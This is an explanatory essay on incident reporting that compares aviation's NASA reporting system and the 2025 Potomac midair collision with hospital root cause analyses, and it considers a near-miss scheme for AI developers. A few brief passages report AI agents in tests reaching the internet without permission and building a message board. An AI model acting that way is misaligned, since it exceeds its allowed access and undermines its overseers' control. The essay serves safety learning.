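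American law also bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a civil suit for damages over the accident, as NTSB's *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic in the Vicinity of Ronald Reagan Washington* (2025) explains. The ban does not mention criminal trials, and lawyers can gather the same facts themselves. But neither a victim's lawyer nor a manufacturer's lawyer can win a case by quoting the NTSB's conclusions, so the NTSB can write about causes without deciding who pays. The reviews that OpenAI and Anthropic published have no such protection.

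### A near miss that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop in Virginia on its way into Dulles Airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for passing the details to other airlines.

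The FAA launched a reporting programme within five months and soon asked NASA to receive the reports. The FAA recognised that its "regulatory and enforcement roles" would put people off, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. Pilots who have broken a rule will hesitate to write to the agency that can suspend their licences. The FAA also runs air traffic control, which many reports concern, so it would have been collecting complaints about itself. NASA has no power to punish pilots and knew a good deal about human error in cockpits. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which the FAA funds, opened on 15 April 1976.

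NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describe what happens to a report:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else fills in a form. An identification strip at the top holds the person's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the form within five working days. They pass reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the name still attached.
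3. If the report describes a hazard that somebody should fix, the analysts can issue an alert without identifying details.
4. They group reports about the same event and choose which to study in full. They may telephone the reporter with questions.
5. They stamp the strip with the date, return it to the reporter and keep no copy. They also delete anything else that could identify the people involved.
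6. They add the reports they have studied to a public database and destroy the originals.

The analysts are mostly experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, so they can tell a serious hazard from a routine complaint. As of 2021, the FAA knew of no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

### What the penalty waiver covers

The stamped strip is also the reporter's proof of having filed, which can save a licence. Suppose, in an invented case, that a controller clears a pilot to 10,000 feet, and the pilot mishears and climbs to 11,000. Radar records the climb, so the FAA learns of it without any help from NASA. It may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

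- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or evidence that the person lacks the qualifications or competence to hold the licence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of aviation rules in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

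The waiver does not apply to air traffic controllers who belong to a separate scheme. It also does not erase the finding, so a pilot who uses the waiver and breaks another rule three years later will not qualify again. The pilot can still file a report, which the FAA cannot use as evidence unless it describes a crime or an accident.

Like a just culture policy, the waiver excludes deliberate violations, but it also depends partly on luck. It applies if the pilot at 11,000 feet frightens another crew, but not if the same mistake causes a collision. There is a practical reason for this distinction. The NTSB investigates accidents whether or not anyone volunteers a report, but often only the people involved know about a near miss.

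### Alerts without authority

NASA's analysts send urgent warnings as Alert Bulletins and less urgent ones as For Your Information notices, and raise some of them in a monthly call with the FAA and others. NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard, so the organisation that receives the warning decides what to do.

NASA presents three replies from 2023 as successes, but they differ a good deal in quality. Los Angeles airport said that a confusing patch of pavement met the standards, but agreed to enlarge the painted "X" there and move it closer to the runway edge. The FAA found that two charts disagreed about which way aircraft should circle while waiting near a navigation beacon, and promised a correction. Charlotte's airport concluded that a ramp controller had given a crew the wrong instructions, and said it was working with its controllers to make sure they gave correct ones. Los Angeles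 airport and the FAA each agreed to change something that every pilot uses. Charlotte's reply dealt only with the controllers, even though the report had come through a system designed to find causes beyond individual error.

By April 2026, NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. It received about 400 reports a month in the early days and now typically receives more than 10,000.

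### What a rise in reports means

Denmark offers striking evidence that protecting people who report incidents leads to more reports. In 2001 its parliament passed a law that required pilots and air traffic controllers to report incidents, protected them from punishment when they did, and made it an offence to reveal who had reported. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by a working group of the Global Aviation Information Network, records that reports in Danish air traffic control rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Because the law also made reporting compulsory, the rise does not show how much protection alone would have achieved.

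It also does not show that flying in Denmark became safer, or more dangerous. The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = flights × hazardous events per flight × share of events that people report.

Danish traffic cannot have become 60 times more dangerous in a year, so nearly all of the increase must have come from controllers reporting a larger share of events. Before the law, the authorities had probably been hearing about less than one in 50 of the events that controllers were willing to report afterwards. The authorities gained a lot of information, but reports can also double while hazards halve, if people report four times the share they did before.

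Report counts also depend on the number of flights. ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a fall of 39%, as the pandemic cut air traffic. When intake recovered in 2023, NASA called the surge a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. Yet in its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, which covers a similar scheme for smaller operators, the Air Charter Safety Foundation treats a fall in reports as an encouraging sign that safety measures are working. Either reading may be right, but if a rise and a fall can both be taken as good news, the count cannot test whether a scheme works.

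Both organisations make more cautious claims elsewhere. The Air Charter Safety Foundation acknowledged in its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) that its members might simply be reporting less. In its *ACSF ASAP MID YEAR SAFETY REVIEW* (2026), it concluded that its data could show where risk was concentrated but not how much the risk had changed. NASA describes the number of accidents that ASRS has prevented as "unknowable".

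It is hard to tell how much reporting has contributed to the decades-long fall in accident rates, because much else changed as reporting grew. After the fatal crash of TWA Flight 514, the FAA also required airliners to carry a device that warns the crew when they are too close to the ground. The device is meant to prevent that kind of accident, and it came into use at about the same time as ASRS. Engines, weather radar, simulators and crew training improved as well.

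Reports may have contributed to these improvements. NASA says that ASRS contributed to crew training in teamwork, collision-avoidance equipment, and the 1981 rule against unnecessary cockpit conversation during critical phases of flight. If so, controlling statistically for better equipment would also remove part of the effect of reporting. The United States introduced ASRS everywhere at once, so it has no comparable group of airlines without it. Britain followed in 1982 and Canada in 1985, but their airlines were buying much the same new aircraft, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of reporting by comparing countries. It is reasonable to believe that reporting prevents accidents, because the mechanism is plausible and some of the resulting fixes are on record, but nobody has measured how many it prevents.

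### The collision near Washington

At 8:48 p.m. on 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The jet was about to land on runway 33. The helicopter was on Route 4, a charted path along the east bank of the Potomac with a ceiling of 200 feet. The NTSB calculated that even a helicopter that kept to the ceiling and the riverbank would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on a normal approach to that runway. The helicopter was above the ceiling and farther from the bank, and the aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

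An investigator looking for the nearest human could easily have blamed the helicopter's instructor pilot or the controller. The pilot twice told the tower that he had the jet in sight and asked for "visual separation", which made his crew responsible for avoiding it. In Homendy's account, he probably answered the first time out of habit, before finding the right aircraft. The controller approved both requests. He was directing both airplanes and helicopters, normally two jobs, and had up to 12 aircraft to follow in the last two minutes.

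The NTSB looked at both men's working conditions. Another Army instructor said he sometimes reported distant traffic in sight before he had seen it, which suggests the habit was not limited to one man. The tower's operations manager described a "make it work" mentality that pushed controllers to the limit of the rules. The controller's radar display warned him of a conflict about 26 seconds before the collision, but such alerts were common at this tower. In research the NTSB cites, 81% to 87% of alerts were nuisance alerts.

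In Tempe, the NTSB listed the safety driver first in its statement of probable cause. For the midair collision over the Potomac, it listed the FAA first, for placing a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, failing to review the route and the available data, and failing to act on recommendations, as Skores reported for CNN. A statement of probable cause doesn't have to begin with the last person who could have acted. Of the 50 recommendations, 33 went to the FAA and eight to the Army, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

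### Fifteen thousand encounters

NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) describes at least six sets of records that contained signs of the danger before the collision. Data from several of them goes into ASIAS, a programme that pools safety data from the FAA and the airlines.

| Record | Close encounters between airplanes and helicopters near the airport | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
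| Automated tracking of aircraft positions | 15,214 from October 2021 to December 2024 | FAA, ASIAS |
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | 85 from February 2020 to October 2024 | Airlines, ASIAS |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | 26 from January 2011 to August 2023 | FAA, ASIAS |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | 90 from March 2013 to March 2024 | FAA, ASIAS |
| ASRS public database | 33 from 1988 to 2024 | Anyone |
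| Army near-miss system | None from October 2019 to February 2025 | Army |

The figure of 15,214 counts every time a helicopter and a commercial airplane came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. This happened about 390 times a month, or once for every 62 commercial take-offs and landings. In many cases the pilots could presumably see each other and were in no danger. Only 85 of the encounters were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. This count is separate from the 85 reports from airline pilots. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, notes that early and later estimates conflicted, partly because the FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter. Another set of radar data shows 348 encounters at 500 feet or less along Routes 1 and 4 between January 2018 and February 2025.

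The ASRS figure probably understates how many reports NASA received, since analysts add only some of them to the public database. Still, 33 reports in 37 years is very few compared with thousands of recorded encounters. Pilots may not notice a helicopter below them, or may not think it worth reporting if they do. The most recent of the 33 dates from April 2024, nine months before the collision. It came from an airline pilot whose collision-avoidance system had warned of a helicopter about 300 feet below that air traffic control had not mentioned. The pilot asked for better separation between landing aircraft and helicopters on the river.

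### Why the warnings led to so little

Part of the explanation is that nobody combined the records. The Army did not take part in ASIAS and did not ask the FAA for data. The airline could see its own pilots' reports but not the tracking data. Helicopters regularly set off collision warnings in airliners, but their operators usually did not find out. Homendy notes that one operator changed its procedures after learning of its part in such events. This suggests that simply passing on the information would have helped.

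The FAA had access to far more information, but used it badly. One of its automated systems flagged 874 risky events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025 for staff to review. The reviewers classed none as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers had reported several close calls in that period. They were mostly checking whether somebody had broken a rule. A helicopter and a jet can pass very close to each other without either crew breaking one, particularly where pilots are allowed to keep themselves apart by eye.

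Controllers at the tower had identified the danger without this data. After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in 2013, close to where the 2025 collision happened, they formed a working group and proposed moving or abolishing that stretch of Route 4. They raised the proposal again in later years. Members recalled that senior managers gave little explanation of why nothing changed. The group also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because the term was used for ground movements and did not fit its chart specification.

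Hindsight makes the tracking data look clearer than they were, because anyone who searches them now knows which airport and runway to look at. That defence doesn't apply to the working group's proposal, which named the place before the crash. The FAA removed that stretch of Route 4 from its charts six weeks after the crash.

Fear played a part, although controllers at the tower said they were comfortable using their voluntary reporting scheme, and people filed 520 reports about the airport through it between 2011 and 2023. Some FAA staff feared retaliation for raising safety problems, and one safety specialist would not talk to investigators until her retirement was final. After the crash, the FAA reassigned the tower's managers, which the NTSB thought was hard to reconcile with a just culture.

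Investigators found that the Army unit was generally non-punitive and that its pilots felt free to speak to their safety officers, yet the pilots had submitted no hazard reports in the year before the crash. Investigators could not establish why, and the NTSB recommended a survey to find out. The unit's safety officer, who was also a pilot, spent about three-quarters of his time on ground safety and occupational health. The Army also had no programme for checking helicopters' flight data, so it did not know that, according to Price, 49% of the helicopters on Route 4 had exceeded the altitude limit at least once. Removing the threat of punishment was not enough to get the unit's pilots to report hazards, and at the FAA, reports did not lead managers to act.

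### The Army's own report

The Army finished its investigation in May 2026, but its findings became public only in October, when Reuters obtained the report (Claims Journal, *Army Report Cites Systematic Failures in Helicopter And Jet Collision*, 2026). The Army found several systemic failures but named two broken radio transmissions as the key factor. The helicopter crew missed the word "circling" in the first, which meant that the jet was about to turn towards runway 33, and most of an instruction to pass behind the jet in the second.

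Both losses mattered. Homendy's account adds that someone in the helicopter blocked the second message by pressing a microphone key for 0.8 seconds. Radio users often talk over one another. The lost words explain the crew's last two minutes, but not why so much depended on their hearing every word. The NTSB's explanation, which begins with the route, accounts for both.

The Army report covers more than the radio. It criticises the FAA's controllers for non-standard wording, and the Army for known altimeter problems, pilots who flew too few hours and weak cooperation with the FAA. A joint working group "did not discuss airspace violations, near-miss reports, or pilot deviations". In October 2026, 20 months after the crash, the Army said it was pursuing an agreement to share data with the FAA. In a letter that month, Homendy credited the Army with significant progress but said it had more to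 do.

### Which of aviation's conditions AI companies share

Kris Shrishak argued in *How to deal with an AI near-miss* (2023) that AI developers should have a near-miss reporting system modelled on aviation's, which is voluntary, confidential and non-punitive. NASA lists healthcare, firefighting, construction and cybersecurity among the fields that have already built their own versions in the United States.

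The events of 2026 support the case for confidential reporting. OpenAI's staff knew in May that agents were reaching the internet without permission, much as United's pilots knew about the danger in the approach to Dulles before TWA's did. A confidential warning then might have prompted Anthropic to search its own test runs about two months earlier than it did.

One airline's warning is often useful to others, partly because airlines use the same charts and aircraft models. A confusing chart affects every crew that uses it, and an airliner model may fly for decades, so warnings about it can stay relevant for a long time. Many businesses also build on the same few AI models, as Amazon did when it based Kiro largely on Anthropic's technology, so a report of one customer's near miss can help thousands of others. But developers' internal test environments differ more than airports do, and a warning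 about a model's behaviour may be out of date when the next version appears a few months later.

The penalty waiver is much harder to copy. It works because the FAA can suspend a pilot's licence. AI engineers usually have no such licence, so a regulator has no comparable penalty to waive. They are more likely to fear dismissal, or a lawsuit for revealing trade secrets. Only the employer or a new law can remove those threats, which makes Denmark a better model than ASRS. Pharmacists, nurses and other licensed professionals who use AI are in a position more like a pilot's, and their regulators could offer them a similar waiver.

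AI also lacks an organization like NASA to receive reports. METR comes closest, but it depends on the companies to invite it. ASRS receives reports directly from individuals, who don't need their employer's permission. NASA was funded by the government and did not depend on the airlines for access. A new body would need similar independence, along with analysts who understand frontier models.

Anonymity may be the most difficult condition to meet. ASRS can hide one pilot's report among the roughly 100,000 it receives each year from airlines, charter companies and private flyers nationwide. Only a few companies run large hacking tests on unreleased models, so a report that agents had built a message board during such a test would point to one of them even if it named no one. That company's managers could quickly work out who had been on call. The recipient might have to hold sensitive reports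 for months, or publish only a general warning such as "check whether agents in your tests can communicate". That would protect the reporter but give other companies less information.

AI companies have one clear advantage because their systems can record almost everything they do. Anthropic could search hundreds of millions of transcripts for incidents that no employee had reported. Aviation has learned to value such records because they capture events that nobody noticed or wanted to admit. However, the FAA had years of such records for events near Washington and did not routinely look for patterns in them. An AI company would need to define what counts as a near miss and assign someone to search its logs for them before an accident happens.

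A scheme for AI would also have to specify who must respond to what the search or the reports reveal. ASRS can only send an alert, and the recipient is usually free to do nothing. An AI scheme could require the company to answer each serious warning in writing by a fixed date, stating what it will change or why it won't. The controllers who asked the FAA to move Route 4 had no right to such an answer.

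## What hospital root cause analyses recommend

Hospital managers usually have to respond when an internal team proposes changes after a serious incident. Most health systems require a root cause analysis, according to *Hospital managers’ experiences of conducting a root cause analysis* (2025), although England's has since replaced the method. In a root cause analysis, a team traces the incident to its underlying causes and recommends corrective actions. Managers are supposed to carry out and track those actions. Since 1997, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has required an analysis after events such as surgery on the wrong part of the body.

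Root cause analysis came from the study of industrial accidents, and its purpose is to look beyond individual mistakes. AHRQ's *Root Cause Analysis* (2019), a primer funded by the US government, describes a patient who had a heart procedure intended for another patient with a similar name. A traditional inquiry might have blamed the nurse who sent the patient without a consent form. The analysts found 17 errors, including one in a scheduling system that identified patients by name instead of record number. But researchers who have read many of these analyses find that few lead to changes to systems like this one, and many lead to retraining.

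### How the analysis runs

*Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients* (Bierbaum, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps after an incident. Staff report it and deal with any immediate danger. Someone then scores its severity, which determines how closely the hospital investigates. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs its own hospitals, scores both the harm and the chance of a repeat. It also scores the harm that could have happened, so a near miss can lead to a full analysis.

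An executive appoints the team. Ideally it includes a chair, a facilitator from the hospital's safety department, clinicians who know the work but had no part in the incident, an outside expert and a patient representative. They read the records, interview staff and build a timeline. The Joint Commission's *Framework for Root Cause Analysis and Corrective Actions* gives them 24 questions to answer.

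To get from the timeline to causes, the team asks "why" repeatedly. Many use the "5 whys", in which each answer becomes the subject of the next question, or a fishbone diagram, which sorts possible causes into branches such as staffing and equipment. In the invented case of the child who received too much gentamicin, a good chain might run like this:

1. Why did the child receive 308 milligrams? The pharmacist approved a draft for that dose.
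2. Why did the pharmacist approve it? Nothing on the approval screen showed that the dose was too high for this patient.
3. Why not? The screen kept the child's weight on a second tab, and the software's maximum dose for children was off.
4. Why was it off? The hospital let staff switch it off without asking the pharmacy.

The team then writes causal statements that each link a condition to its effect on people's work and to the harm. One might read: "The approval screen put the patient's weight on a second tab, which made the pharmacist less likely to notice that the dose was too high, and this led to the overdose." A recommendation should change the condition at the start of the statement. An executive approves the report, and each recommendation gets an owner and a deadline. In Hong Kong's public hospitals, teams have eight weeks to submit the report, and head office meets with each hospital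 every six months to check progress.

In *Effective interventions and implementation strategies to reduce adverse drug events* (2008), Mills, Neily and colleagues examined 143 VA analyses of medication incidents. The analyses took between 6 and 1,590 hours of staff time, with a median of 35.

### Ranking actions by strength

The VA's National Center for Patient Safety ranks corrective actions as weak, medium or strong, and an action ranks higher the less it relies on people behaving differently. *Our first review* (Kwok, Mah and Pang, 2020) describes a recurring error in Hong Kong that shows the difference. Doctors prescribed drugs to patients with a known allergy to them, and staff gave the drugs. The allergy had been typed into a free-text box, so the prescribing software could not match it to the drug and raised no alert.

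| Strength | Typical actions | Action for the allergy error |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Training, new policies, warnings, double checks | Train staff to check allergy histories |
| Medium | Checklists, audits, more staff, software changes | Convert free-text allergies into coded entries that the software can check |
| Strong | Changes to buildings, standard equipment, simpler processes, forcing functions | Make the software refuse the prescription until a senior doctor overrides it |

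Some Hong Kong teams recommended the training, and others recommended the coded entries. The strong action is an example added to illustrate a forcing function, a design that stops the user from continuing until the problem is dealt with.

On this ranking, Amazon's training and peer review after the Kiro outage would probably both be weak, and OpenAI's planned automatic termination of test runs would be strong.

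### What the audits found

Four groups of researchers have applied the VA ranking, or one like it, to hospitals' own recommendations.

Kwok and colleagues read all 214 reports on serious events in Hong Kong's 43 public hospitals over two years. Two of them classified every recommendation independently, and the third settled disagreements. Training and counselling made up 61% of the 760 recommendations.

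*Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation* (Lea, Lawton and colleagues, 2023) pooled earlier studies from six countries and territories, including the Hong Kong study, so the two audits partly overlap. The team extracted 4,579 recommendations and could rank 3,262 of them. Of those, 6.8% were strong, such as standardising equipment or simplifying a process. The team set aside another 656 as too vague, although 280 of these consisted of the words "provide counseling", which Kwok and colleagues would have counted as weak.

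In *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled 300 investigations of the most serious incidents in three Australian states, 100 from each. Five researchers split the reports and met weekly to settle doubtful cases. Some recommendations contained several actions, so the 1,006 recommendations received 1,314 ratings.

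In *Improvement proposals and actions in medication error reports*, Valkonen, Haatainen and colleagues (2024) classified 5,463 reports that staff at a Finnish university hospital had filed over five years. These reports were more routine than root cause analyses, and a ward manager usually dealt with each one alone.

| Audit | What the researchers rated | Strong | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
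| Kwok and colleagues | 760 recommendations | 2% | 15% | 82% |
| Lea and colleagues (2023) | 3,262 recommendations that fitted the ranking | 6.8% | 28.2% | 65.0% |
| Bowditch and colleagues | 1,314 ratings of recommended actions | 6% | 51% | 43% |
| Valkonen and colleagues | Actions recorded in 5,463 reports | 1.9% | 9.2% | 47.1% |

In the Finnish reports, the remaining 42% recorded no action or one too vague to classify.

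Strong actions are rare in every audit, but the split between medium and weak is less reliable. Australian hospitals look much better than Hong Kong's, and they recommended training far less often. But their most common recommendation was to review or improve an existing policy, which counts as medium, whereas writing a new policy counts as weak. Nurses may not notice much difference between the two. If the 250 policy reviews counted as weak, Australia's weak share would rise from 43% to 62%.

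Counting individual recommendations may also make hospitals look worse than they are. If a team recommends one forcing function and four training sessions, only 20% of its recommendations are strong, yet the forcing function might be all it needs. Of the 300 Australian investigations, 61 (about one in five) led to at least one strong recommendation. That share is still low, but it is a fairer measure than 6%.

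Teams blaming individuals only partly explains why recommendations are weak. In Hong Kong, 46% of the root causes concerned staff behaviour and 49% concerned the system, but just 2% of the recommendations were strong. So teams often found a problem in the system and still recommended something weak. The 49% includes gaps in education and training, for which more training is the natural answer. Without those gaps, the system's share falls to 32%, still far more than the 2% of recommendations that were strong.

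In Australia, 47% of the ratings of contributing factors were at the level of people. This category includes team communication and the patient's own condition as well as staff decisions, so the figure does not mean that investigators blamed staff half the time. Although nearly every report stated that the team had taken a systems approach, 32 investigations named factors only at the level of people and another 70 named no contributing factors. These counts are a clearer sign of trouble than the 47%.

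The Finnish hospital asked staff who reported an error to suggest an improvement, and 253 of them suggested something strong. The hospital recorded a strong action in only 25 of those cases. In 98 it recorded a weak one, most often a discussion or a reminder, and in 95 it recorded nothing or something vague. Some of the suggestions were probably unrealistic, such as a new patient record system, and managers may have acted without writing it down. But one manager clearly described a latent condition, explaining that cuts to nursing staff had led surgical clinics to stop checking the medication lists of patients who were not having an operation. The researchers had to classify the entry as vague because the manager proposed nothing to fix it.

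### Why the method still ends in retraining

Many investigators have had little training. When Kwok and colleagues did their study, Hong Kong's hospital authority had last run a central course on root cause analysis in 2009. Most team members were experienced clinicians who had qualified before medical schools there taught safety science. The most common root cause in their reports was "violation" of a policy, at 30%. In safety research, a violation is deliberate, but many of the reports that cited one described someone who had forgotten a step or was unaware of the situation. Those are honest errors under a just culture policy, and the wrong label could have led a manager to treat them as misconduct.

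Investigators also look where information is easiest to get. The Australian teams relied mostly on interviews and documents, which, according to Bowditch and colleagues, bring out what individuals did. In the gentamicin case, investigators would learn from an interview and the log that the pharmacist approved the draft and that a policy required a check. They would have to watch someone work through the queue for an afternoon to learn that the policy was impossible to follow.

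The "5 whys" can make this worse, because the format allows one answer to each question. Asked why the pharmacist approved the draft, a team might write that the pharmacist did not check the weight. Asked why not, it might write that the pharmacist forgot, although the policy required the check. The next answer might be that nobody had reminded the department about the policy lately. Each answer may be true, but together they lead to a refresher course. This chain differs from the better one only in its answer to the second question, and the method has no rule for choosing between the two answers. The team can stop at a cause it knows how to fix, which was one of Rasmussen's stop rules. AHRQ notes a related objection to the term "root cause analysis", that calling one or two factors "causes" draws attention away from how they combined.

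A team that finds the right cause still has to turn it into a recommendation, and it has less help with this than with finding the cause. None of the studies in the 2023 review by Lea and colleagues reported a specific method for doing so. In one Hong Kong case, a patient received the wrong dose of gentamicin. The investigating team named unclear communication between a nurse, a dispenser and a pharmacist as a root cause, but did not say what had been unclear. It recommended telling other staff about the incident at a training forum and a nurses' meeting.

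Health staff in New South Wales told Bierbaum and colleagues that the 60-day limit there led to rushed recommendations. One wanted 60 days to establish the findings and another month to decide what to do about them. Others thought deadlines kept people accountable. Staff also feel that they have to recommend something, so they fall back on training or a new policy, and carrying out these routine recommendations leaves less time for better ones.

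The limits of a local team's authority may matter most. All of Hong Kong's public hospitals share one electronic record system. If a team finds a flaw in it, the proposed correction has to pass through committees at the hospital and at head office, and then feasibility tests, which usually takes months and sometimes years. The team can hold a training session without anyone else's permission. The invented hospital would face the same difficulty with its AI tool, because the supplier decides where the weight appears on the screen and the hospital can only request a change.

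Bierbaum and colleagues describe a "learned powerlessness" among some of the people they interviewed. In these cases, a team identifies a problem and its solution but leaves the solution out of the report because executives are unlikely to approve the money. If the team does include it, executives may weaken it before they sign. A participant from Victoria described the typical first response to a draft as "No, you can't say that."

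Kwok and colleagues propose analysing similar incidents together, partly because separate teams had come up with inconsistent remedies for the same allergy problem. This should help teams see patterns, but it may not lead to stronger actions. The VA hospitals that Mills and colleagues studied already did this for medication incidents. Their 111 combined reviews covered 4,834 incidents, and 26% of the resulting actions were training, compared with 22% for analyses of single incidents. A larger set of cases may give a team a better argument for a software change, but it does not by itself give the team more authority if executives will not pay for one.

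### Whether the ranking predicts what works

These audits all measure recommendations rather than harm, so drawing conclusions about harm from them requires assuming that strong actions prevent more of it than weak ones. This is plausible, since a barrier still works when staff are tired or rushed, and a reminder often does not. But the ranking is a judgement about likely effect, and the 2023 review by Lea and colleagues found that health services use such rankings with very little evidence behind them.

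The rankings also disagree with one another. Valkonen and colleagues compared three of them before building their own. One rates standardising a process as strong, while the other two rate it as medium. Two rate warnings and reminders as low, and the third rates them as medium. Valkonen and colleagues rated automation as strong and standardisation as medium, and found that 1.9% of the actions in their hospital were strong. Under the ranking closest to the VA's, which rates standardisation as strong and automation as medium, the share would be about 4%.

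Mills and colleagues came closest to testing the idea. They asked safety managers at 119 VA facilities how well each action from their medication analyses had worked. The hospitals had fully carried out 560 of these actions and measured the results. Consistent with the ranking, managers were less likely to report that things were "much better" after training and more likely to report improvement after changes to equipment or computers.

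But the links were very weak. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one, training scored −0.12 and equipment 0.10. Changes to bedside care, many of which presumably depended on staff working differently, did as well as equipment. The detailed result for training without other action shows only that managers reported large improvements less often. The paper's summary describes such training as "associated with worse outcomes", which sounds as if it did harm.

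The outcomes were also the managers' ratings of actions taken at their own hospitals, and such ratings tend to be favorable. In a separate VA study of intensive care, included in the 2023 review by Lea and colleagues, local managers judged that 84% of 277 completed actions had made things better or much better, and that none had made them worse.

### Whether root cause analysis reduces harm

There is little direct evidence on whether root cause analyses reduce harm. Martín-Delgado, Martínez-García and colleagues (2020), in *How much of root cause analysis translates into improved patient safety*, searched for studies up to the end of 2018 and found 21 that met their criteria. Only two established, to some extent, that the analyses had made patients safer. Ten of the 21 named recommendations as the method's main weakness. The review concluded that the method is useful for finding causes but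 not for putting effective remedies in place.

That lack of evidence does not prove that the method fails. Most of the 21 studies may have been unable to detect a fall in harm, because serious incidents of any one kind are rare. Suppose a hospital makes a particular fatal error once in five years on average. After one such death, it has a 67% chance of going two years without another even if it changes nothing. If a new safeguard halves the risk, the chance rises to 82%, so two years without a death at one hospital would not show whether the safeguard worked. Across 100 such hospitals, the same safeguard would cut the expected number of deaths in two years from 40 to 20, which researchers could detect. But few people have compared hospitals on that scale.

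In 2013, Percarpio and Watts compared 139 VA medical centres in a study that the VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Root Cause Analysis* lists among its publications. According to AHRQ's summary, centres that carried out more analyses had lower rates of adverse events than those that carried out fewer than four. Hospitals with more incidents have more to analyse, which would produce the opposite pattern, so the result is more encouraging than it may look.

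The study still does not show that the analyses prevented adverse events, because it compared hospitals with one another and did not follow what happened when a hospital started doing more analyses. A hospital with a stable, well-staffed safety department will probably complete more analyses and also prevent harm in other ways. Later events at the VA make this explanation more credible. GAO, the US government's audit office, found that the number of completed analyses there fell by 18% between 2010 and 2014, while incident reports rose by 7%. A VA team that looked into the drop blamed high turnover among safety managers and a decline in the culture of safety. If staffing and culture determine how many analyses a hospital completes, they may also explain why hospitals that complete more of them have fewer adverse events.

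*Does root cause analysis improve patient safety?* (Shah, Falconer and Cimiotti, 2022) reviewed ten studies of changes that VA hospitals had made after root cause analyses, and all ten reported an improvement. This is a much more positive result than Martín-Delgado and colleagues found, but the two reviews asked somewhat different questions. Shah and colleagues looked only at changes that hospitals had actually made, in a health system with an unusually well-developed programme. All ten studies also looked back at past events, and they measured success in different ways. Hospitals tend to investigate after a bad run, which is usually followed by a better one whatever anybody does. Researchers are also less likely to write up a change that failed.

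People who investigate hospital incidents are divided about what the investigations achieve. Bierbaum and colleagues surveyed about 100 health staff and safety experts, nearly all of them Australian, and 95% agreed that investigations are a valuable use of resources. Two-thirds (68%) agreed that the resulting actions prevent similar incidents, but only 36% agreed that recommendations lead to real improvements in patient safety, and 42% disagreed that hospitals reliably carry them out. Preventing incidents should improve safety, so the answers probably depend a good deal on the wording. Most of the respondents who described their role carried out such investigations themselves, and people seldom say their own work is a poor use of resources, so the 36% is more informative than the 95%. One participant in Queensland had a dashboard showing that staff had signed off recommendations as complete,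 but did not believe that most of the old ones had ever been properly implemented.

A hospital can find out whether a remedy works without waiting years for another death, because the error behind a death usually happens far more often than the death does. In the invented hospital, two pharmacists had caught the same mistake in the month before the overdose. If the hospital adds a unit to the weight field, it can count how many drafts with the wrong weight reach the pharmacists before and after the change. An AI tool that logs every draft and correction would supply the numbers even if the pharmacists reported nothing.

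## Blame-free reporting in hospitals and England's change of method

An AI tool can log every draft that a pharmacist corrects, but many errors on a ward leave no such record, so managers learn of them only if someone reports them. Hospitals have therefore copied blame-free reporting from aviation, and England has changed its rules for investigating the incidents that staff report. Researchers know a fair amount about how such changes affect staff and what investigators write, but much less about whether they make patients safer.

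### Why a well-run ward can look dangerous

Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher who studies organisations, expected well-led hospital units to make fewer drug errors. She tested this in eight units at two teaching hospitals, according to *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Psych Safety's summary of her 1996 paper. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days, depending on the unit. The study also surveyed 159 staff about their unit and its nurse manager.

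The units with better-rated managers had more recorded errors. The correlation between the recorded error rate and the quality of the manager's coaching was 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match. Either good managers ran units that made more mistakes, or their staff hid fewer of them.

Edmondson found support for the second explanation by splitting the errors according to how investigators had learned of them. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only because somebody volunteered them, and 0.31 for errors that investigators also found in the charts. With only eight units, the lower figure could easily be chance. Another researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and this ranking closely matched the error rates in all but one unit. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient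 described being made to feel "on trial".

The study shows why a manager can't rank wards by their reports, but not that open units are safer, because nobody could count the errors that went undetected. Suppose one ward makes 10 errors a month and its staff reveal eight, while another makes 20 and its staff reveal four. The second ward looks safer because it reports half as many errors, though it makes twice as many. If a better manager then persuades its staff to reveal more, and the hospital treats the higher count as a failure, the staff will learn to report fewer errors again.

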